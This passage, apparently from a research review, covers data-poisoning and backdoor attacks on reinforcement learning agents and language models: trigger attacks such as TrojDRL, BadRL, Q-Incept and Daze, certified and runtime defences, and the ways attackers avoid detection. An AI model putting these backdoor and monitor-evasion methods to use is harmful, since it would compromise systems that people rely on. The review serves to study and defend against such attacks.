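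To apply this to actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 agents with different random noise and use their votes to estimate how likely such training is to produce an agent that prefers each action. In a simplified version of the guarantee, changes can multiply or divide each probability by at most a factor that grows with the number of changes. If "left" has a probability of 0.90 and "stay" has 0.10, "left" remains ahead as long as the factor is below 3, because 0.90/3 and 0.10 × 3 are both 0.30. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, the factor has to stay below about 1.04.

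A close vote is therefore a weakness here too. Because the 50 agents are only a sample, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty. A 26–24 vote is too close to show which action is more likely, so it provides no guarantee.

The table compares this defence with Liu and colleagues' rerun of COPA, using DQN and a noise level that gives a similar return.

| Game | Defence | Average return | Average changes tolerated | Highest number tolerated |
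|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Freeway | Differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |

The highest tolerances Liu and colleagues report are about five times as large as COPA's highest, but in an average Breakout state their tolerance is only about 15% larger. The comparison understates their advantage in one respect, because they count an altered trajectory as one change, while Wu and colleagues count it as two in COPA.

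More noise raises the number of changes the agents can tolerate but lowers their return. Without noise, the DQN agents scored 385 in Breakout. At the highest noise level, they scored 268 and tolerated 16.9 changes on average.

Because the noise limits how much the whole policy can change, it also limits the loss of expected return. The method does not need to search through the game, so it works with full-length episodes, continuous actions and environments that involve chance. In Freeway, it guarantees that return falls by less than half if an attacker poisons up to 7.17% of the trajectories, compared with 0.008% for COPA. In numbers of trajectories, this is roughly a sevenfold improvement, from about ten to 70. The percentages differ by much more, a factor of about 900, because the datasets are very different sizes. Liu and colleagues used 976 trajectories, whereas the figure for COPA must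 refer to the original dataset, since 0.008% of 976 is less than one trajectory.

Liu and colleagues also attacked their own defence, in a simulation of a running cheetah. Agents trained with noise scored 87.0 on clean data.

| Attack on the rewards | Share of trajectories | Average return | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 10% | 79.7 | 48.8 |
| Rewards with reversed sign | 10% | 68.5 | 48.8 |
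| Random rewards | 20% | 75.9 | 23.2 |
| Rewards with reversed sign | 20% | 61.0 | 23.2 |

The returns stayed well above the guaranteed minimum. But these simple attacks weren't designed to defeat this defence, so a better attack might push returns closer to the minimum.

### Other guarantees for agents and language models

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) also limits harm, but doesn't guarantee that the policy's action in any particular state stays the same. For several agents that learn from stored human feedback, it proves that the part of their shortfall due to corruption grows no faster than the square root of the corrupted share of the data. Reducing that share from 1% to 0.01% therefore makes this part of the bound ten times smaller.

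*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) addresses a weakness in the vote-counting argument, which assumes that a single change to any network's training data could flip its vote. The paper uses information from inside the networks to calculate a voting ensemble's worst-case robustness to attacks that change only the training labels.

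Voting has also worked for language models, against more poison than the counting argument covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) split a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts, trained a model on each and let the models vote on every token. An attacker manipulated 10% of the whole dataset to plant content about a chosen subject. The attack succeeded 35.7% of the time on a single model and 1.5% on the ensemble when the subject was Donald Trump, and 24.3% and 1.6% when it was Starbucks. Poison spread over 10% of the data would almost certainly reach all 20 parts, so counting the models with poisoned data would guarantee nothing. The ensemble still resisted the attack because training on poisoned data was usually not enough to make a model produce the planted content.

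## Why attackers often choose the states that matter most

Attackers may target an important choice even though it may be harder to change, depending on what they want. Some want the agent to take a particular action in a target state, whatever the consequences, while others want to lower its return as much as possible. Sun and colleagues argue that lowering the return is usually harder than steering the agent towards a policy picked in advance, because the attacker first has to work out the worst way to act. Most attackers also want to stay unnoticed, so the agent has to behave normally whenever someone is likely to check.

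### Weighing difficulty against harm

An attacker who wants to lower the return can compare target states by their expected harm:

expected harm = chance that the attack changes the action × return lost if it does

An agent that switches from "left" to "stay" loses 0.01 in FAR and 0.80 in NEAR. The table compares a hypothetical attack on FAR that works 95% of the time with attacks on NEAR that work less often.

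| Target state | Chance of success | Return lost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | 95% | 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| NEAR | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| NEAR | 5% | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| NEAR | 1% | 0.80 | 0.008 |

NEAR is the better target unless its chance of success falls below about 1.2%, which is one-eightieth of the chance in FAR. These success rates are invented, but the tests on image classifiers give a rough idea of how much difficulty can vary. The most resistant images in those tests needed about 50 times the poisoning budget of the least resistant ones. If NEAR needed 50 times as much poison as FAR, attacking it would still do 1.6 times as much harm per unit of budget as attacking FAR, although a strict limit on each change to a reward could make the attack on NEAR impossible.

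The expected loss also depends on how often the agent reaches the state. If every game passes through FAR but only one in a hundred reaches NEAR, an attack with a 50% chance of success in NEAR causes an expected loss of 0.004 per game, less than the 0.0095 from FAR.

An attacker who needs the agent's scores to look normal prefers states that matter less. An agent that always chooses "stay" in NEAR wins 10% of the points that pass through that state, instead of 90%. Someone who watches two such points will see the poisoned agent lose both 81% of the time, compared with 1% for a clean agent. In FAR, the mistake lowers the win rate only from 90% to 89%, so a tester would need about 5,700 points for an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test.

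The attacker can get around this by picking a critical state that testers are unlikely to reach, or by using a trigger so that the mistake appears only on demand. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) say that a trigger attack aims to make the score as low as possible when the trigger is present and keep it close to normal when it isn't.

### Attacking a trained agent at the right moment

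Researchers first tested attacks at critical moments on agents that had finished training. In five Atari games, Lin and colleagues tampered with the screen only at steps where the agent strongly preferred one action over another, to push it towards its least preferred action. On average, attacking a quarter of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them. In one Pong game, a tampered screen made the agent move down instead of up as the ball approached, and it missed. Tampering while the ball was far away had no effect on the score.

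Lin and colleagues compared their method with attacking every step, but not with attacking a random quarter of the steps. Timing may therefore not explain all of the reduction in attacked steps, since a modest number of mistakes could be enough to ruin a game. The result does show that a strong preference gives little protection against tampering, because the attacks succeeded at the steps where the agents' preferences were strongest. Poisoning may be different, since it has to change the policy itself.

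An attacker may be able to steer an agent into a critical state rather than wait for one. In three of the five games, Lin and colleagues steered an agent to a chosen state within 40 steps more than 70% of the time.

### Poisoning only the costliest states

In TrojDRL, the trigger is a small patch in the corner of the screen. Kiourti and colleagues showed it to the agents at regular intervals during training, regardless of what was happening in the game. Across six Atari games, the poisoned agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present and otherwise played about as well as clean agents. The attacker had to alter as few as 20,000 of 80 million training observations, or 0.025%.

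Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, argue that much of this effort is wasted on states where a wrong action may not matter, such as the start of a Breakout game. They rank states by attack value, the return lost by taking the target action instead of the best one and then playing as well as possible. The attacker estimates these losses in a simulator and poisons only the highest-ranked states, in training and when the trained agent plays. In Pong and Breakout, the attack poisoned 0.003% of the training samples, about an eighth of TrojDRL's share.

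The next table compares the two attacks, which apparently had the same small budget. The score lost is how far the attacked agent's score falls below a normally trained agent's when the attacker uses the trigger.

| Game | Target action taken: BadRL / TrojDRL | Score lost: BadRL / TrojDRL | Steps attacked during play: BadRL / TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% / 99% | 100% / 88% | 4.7% / 12.5% |
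| Breakout | 100% / 27% | 85% / 3% | 0.5% / 1.0% |
| Q*bert | 100% / 35% | 76% / 5% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| Space Invaders | 100% / 16% | 76% / 33% | 4.9% / 8.6% |

BadRL measured its success rates in the states where the target action reduces the agent's reward the most, and the agents took that action every time. This is fairly strong evidence that an attack with a trigger can work even when the choice of action matters a lot. In Breakout, interfering with one step in 200 removed most of the score.

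BadRL also tailors the trigger to each state, so it is harder to say how much of its efficiency comes from choosing important states. A variant that tailored the trigger in a different way succeeded only 0.43% of the time in Breakout, so choosing important states is evidently not enough on its own.

Sun and colleagues also limit how often they attack, but they choose training updates instead of states. At each update, the attacker estimates how much the available poison would change the policy, and poisons only the updates where the change would be largest. In almost all tests, across four learning algorithms and five simulated tasks, this lowered the return more than poisoning random updates.

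With this method, Sun and colleagues look for a high chance of changing the agent's behaviour, while Cui and colleagues look for a large loss. Sun and colleagues measure a change in the policy by the largest shift in action probabilities in any state, so a shift in FAR counts as much as an equal one in NEAR. They justify this by showing that the change in the policy and the largest advantage of any action limit how far the return can fall. They assume that this advantage stays roughly constant during training, so a larger change in the policy can do more harm. The attacker considers returns directly only when deciding how to alter the data.

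### Why a trigger weakens the protection from agreement

The agreement among clean agents applies to ordinary screens. They have never received a reward on a screen with a patch in the corner, so they have learned no preference there. They may still act as if the patch weren't there, because the rest of the screen looks familiar. Kiourti and colleagues' clean Breakout agent lasted 723 steps on average before losing a life with the patch showing continuously. But this behavior only carries over from other screens, and the attacker supplies all the experience that a poisoned agent gets with the patch. The poisoned agent lasted 24 steps with the patch, roughly the time between two hits of the ball, and about as long as a clean agent without it.

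Ordinary experience in similar states might correct a mistake planted in NEAR. It has less effect on a mistake tied to a trigger, such as the watermark in Breakout, because that mistake need not change how the agent plays when the trigger is absent. Cui and colleagues prove that a policy can always respond to a trigger as the attacker intends and otherwise play as well as possible, provided that observations with the trigger never occur naturally and each target state has a single best action. The proof doesn't establish how much poison is needed to teach a neural network such a policy.

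This explanation no longer holds if the trigger can occur naturally. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) trained an agent to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Their trigger was a cross or T shape made of lava squares, which can appear in the game without tampering. They changed the rewards so that, when this pattern was visible, the agent earned a reward only by stepping into it. The trained agent reached its goal in 97 of 100 games without the pattern and went to the lava in 94 of 100 games with it.

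A clean agent trained on the same grids would have learned to avoid that lava, so this attack overcame a preference that clean training data supports, in a state where the choice matters a great deal. However, Ashcraft and Karra controlled the whole environment and didn't try to minimize the amount of poisoned data. They report that training often succeeded when 10% to 20% of the data contained the trigger, which is hundreds of times TrojDRL's share. Their result shows that the attack is possible, but not that it works with little poisoned data. They expect natural triggers to be harder to detect because nothing on the screen looks out of place.

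### Limits on rewards make the value gap matter again

When the trigger is present, TrojDRL and similar attacks reward the agent for taking the target action and penalise it for taking any other. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) point out that these rewards can be far outside the range the game normally produces. In Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and a later attack called SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A simple check would catch these values, and many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range anyway.

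When rewards have to stay in range, the attacker may not be able to compensate for the future reward the agent loses by taking the target action. In one example from the paper, the agent can choose an action that leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, or one that ends the game with no reward. At γ = 0.99, the first action has a discounted return of 99. If the second is the target action, the attacker can give the agent at most a single reward of 1 for taking it.

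More generally, suppose two actions normally bring the same immediate reward. By changing only that reward, the attacker can close the gap between them only if it is no larger than the difference between the highest and lowest rewards allowed. In the paddle game this difference is 1, so an attacker could still plant "stay" in both FAR and NEAR. If missing the ball also ended the game and took another ten points from the agent, the gap in NEAR would be more than 8, and the attack would fail there but still work in FAR.

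The table shows how much the limits matter in Atari games. It gives the share of the time that agents took the target action when the trigger was present. The figures without limits come from a later paper, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used the same target actions. The last column is for Q-Incept, the attack that Rathbun, Oprea and Amato designed to work within the limits.

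| Game | TrojDRL, no limits | TrojDRL, limits | SleeperNets, no limits | SleeperNets, limits | Q-Incept, limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 88.2% | 22.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Frogger | 95.7% | 4.4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Pac-Man | 98.6% | 13.5% | 100% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 98.5% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The poisoning budget was 0.3% of time steps, or 0.1% for the Breakout attacks with limits. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Breakout is easy to poison because single actions usually matter little there, and the player can often stay still for several steps without consequence. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong time can lose the game immediately.

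This fits the idea that important choices are harder to change, but the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and didn't measure how much the actions matter. The target action also differed between games. Within Breakout, as in the watermark test, success rates were too high for the choices in important states to have been very hard to change.

Larger budgets sometimes made the older attacks less successful. In Frogger, SleeperNets succeeded 46% of the time with a budget of 0.1% but never with 0.3%. Perhaps the target action remained a bad choice despite the altered rewards, so more examples of it helped the agent learn to avoid it.

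### Attacks that get around the limits

Q-Incept hides how much worse the target action is instead of trying to outweigh the difference. The attacker edits the agent's record of its actions, relabeling some successful ones as the target action. The agent then credits real, good outcomes to the wrong action. The attacker estimates action values to find suitable actions to relabel, so the information that shows which choices matter also helps the attacker change them.

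Q-Incept succeeded 100% of the time in five of seven environments. In a simulation of defending a computer network, it succeeded 93% of the time, but without the edited actions it stayed below 5%. The hardest environment was Highway Merge, a driving simulation in which the target action was to merge right. Q-Incept succeeded there 62% of the time, even with 10% of the data poisoned, while TrojDRL and SleeperNets stayed below 4%. Rathbun and colleagues list three likely reasons: a crash ends the episode and forfeits all later reward; rewards are never negative, so the attacker can't penalise the agent; and agents learn the task very quickly. A large loss from the target action may still offer some protection, though the experiment can't separate its effect from the other two.

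Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, needs no access to rewards. The attacker supplies the simulator in which the agent trains. When the trigger appears and the agent does not take the target action, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a while. If the agent does take the target action, the simulator skips that move and the agent chooses again without the trigger. During training, then, the agent loses whatever reward the random actions forgo unless it takes the target action, which carries no penalty.

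True criticality measures that loss. The loss from one random action is 0.55 in NEAR and 0.01 in FAR, so the agent has a much stronger incentive to follow the trigger in NEAR. This kind of attack should therefore change important choices more easily than unimportant ones. This is an inference from the attack's design, because Rathbun and colleagues did not compare success rates between states.

Their overall success rates were 98% to nearly 100% in the four Atari games and 92% to 99% in three simulated robot tasks. They also transferred poisoned agents to real robots. When the trigger appeared, one robot accelerated into a collision at an intersection, and another turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports attacks that used printed triggers against a real wheeled robot, even though the attacker controlled only part of what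 the robot sensed.

### Defences that watch the agent while it plays

Checking for impossible rewards catches the older attacks but not Q-Incept or Daze. Another defence filters each observation to remove anything that doesn't occur in clean data. Against Q-Incept in Q*bert, it reduced the attack's success rate to 18% without reducing the agent's return much. But when the attacker trained the agent to respond to what was left of the trigger after filtering, no setting of the filter both stopped the attack and let the agent play well.

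*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) monitors the agent's outputs instead of its inputs. It records the average probability of each action in clean runs, and how much that probability varies, then checks for unusual departures while the agent plays. If these persist, it sometimes replaces the agent's action with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs. In Breakout with the trigger present, this raised the average score from 33 to 518, compared with 445 for the undefended agent without the trigger.

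BehaviorGuard's advantage over older defences was clearest against attacks that keep rewards within limits. On a scale where 0 is the poisoned agent's performance and 1 is full recovery, it scored 1.09. SHINE and BIRD, which try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent, scored 0.72 and 0.64.

This defence is less suited to stopping a single mistake at a critical moment. By default, it acts only after five suspicious steps in a row, and then replaces the action only half the time. By then, a paddle that stays still in NEAR would already have missed the ball. Yu and colleagues found the defence more reliable against sustained changes in behaviour than against isolated ones. They have not yet tested it on attackers who keep the agent's action probabilities close to normal.

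Some newer defences may react faster. *PolicyGuard* (2026) works on individual steps, and its tests include TrojDRL. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses Monte Carlo planning, which simulates many possible continuations and could in principle show that an action is about to cause a large loss. *Plan2Cleanse* also describes a 2025 attack that directly alters a trained agent's weights, so limiting how much training data an attacker can change does not protect against it.

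BehaviorGuard and the filtering defence both need examples of clean behaviour or clean observations. A victim of Daze may have neither, because all the training data comes from the attacker's simulator. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code people can inspect, but they warn that an attacker could disguise the random actions as a standard technique for making agents more robust.
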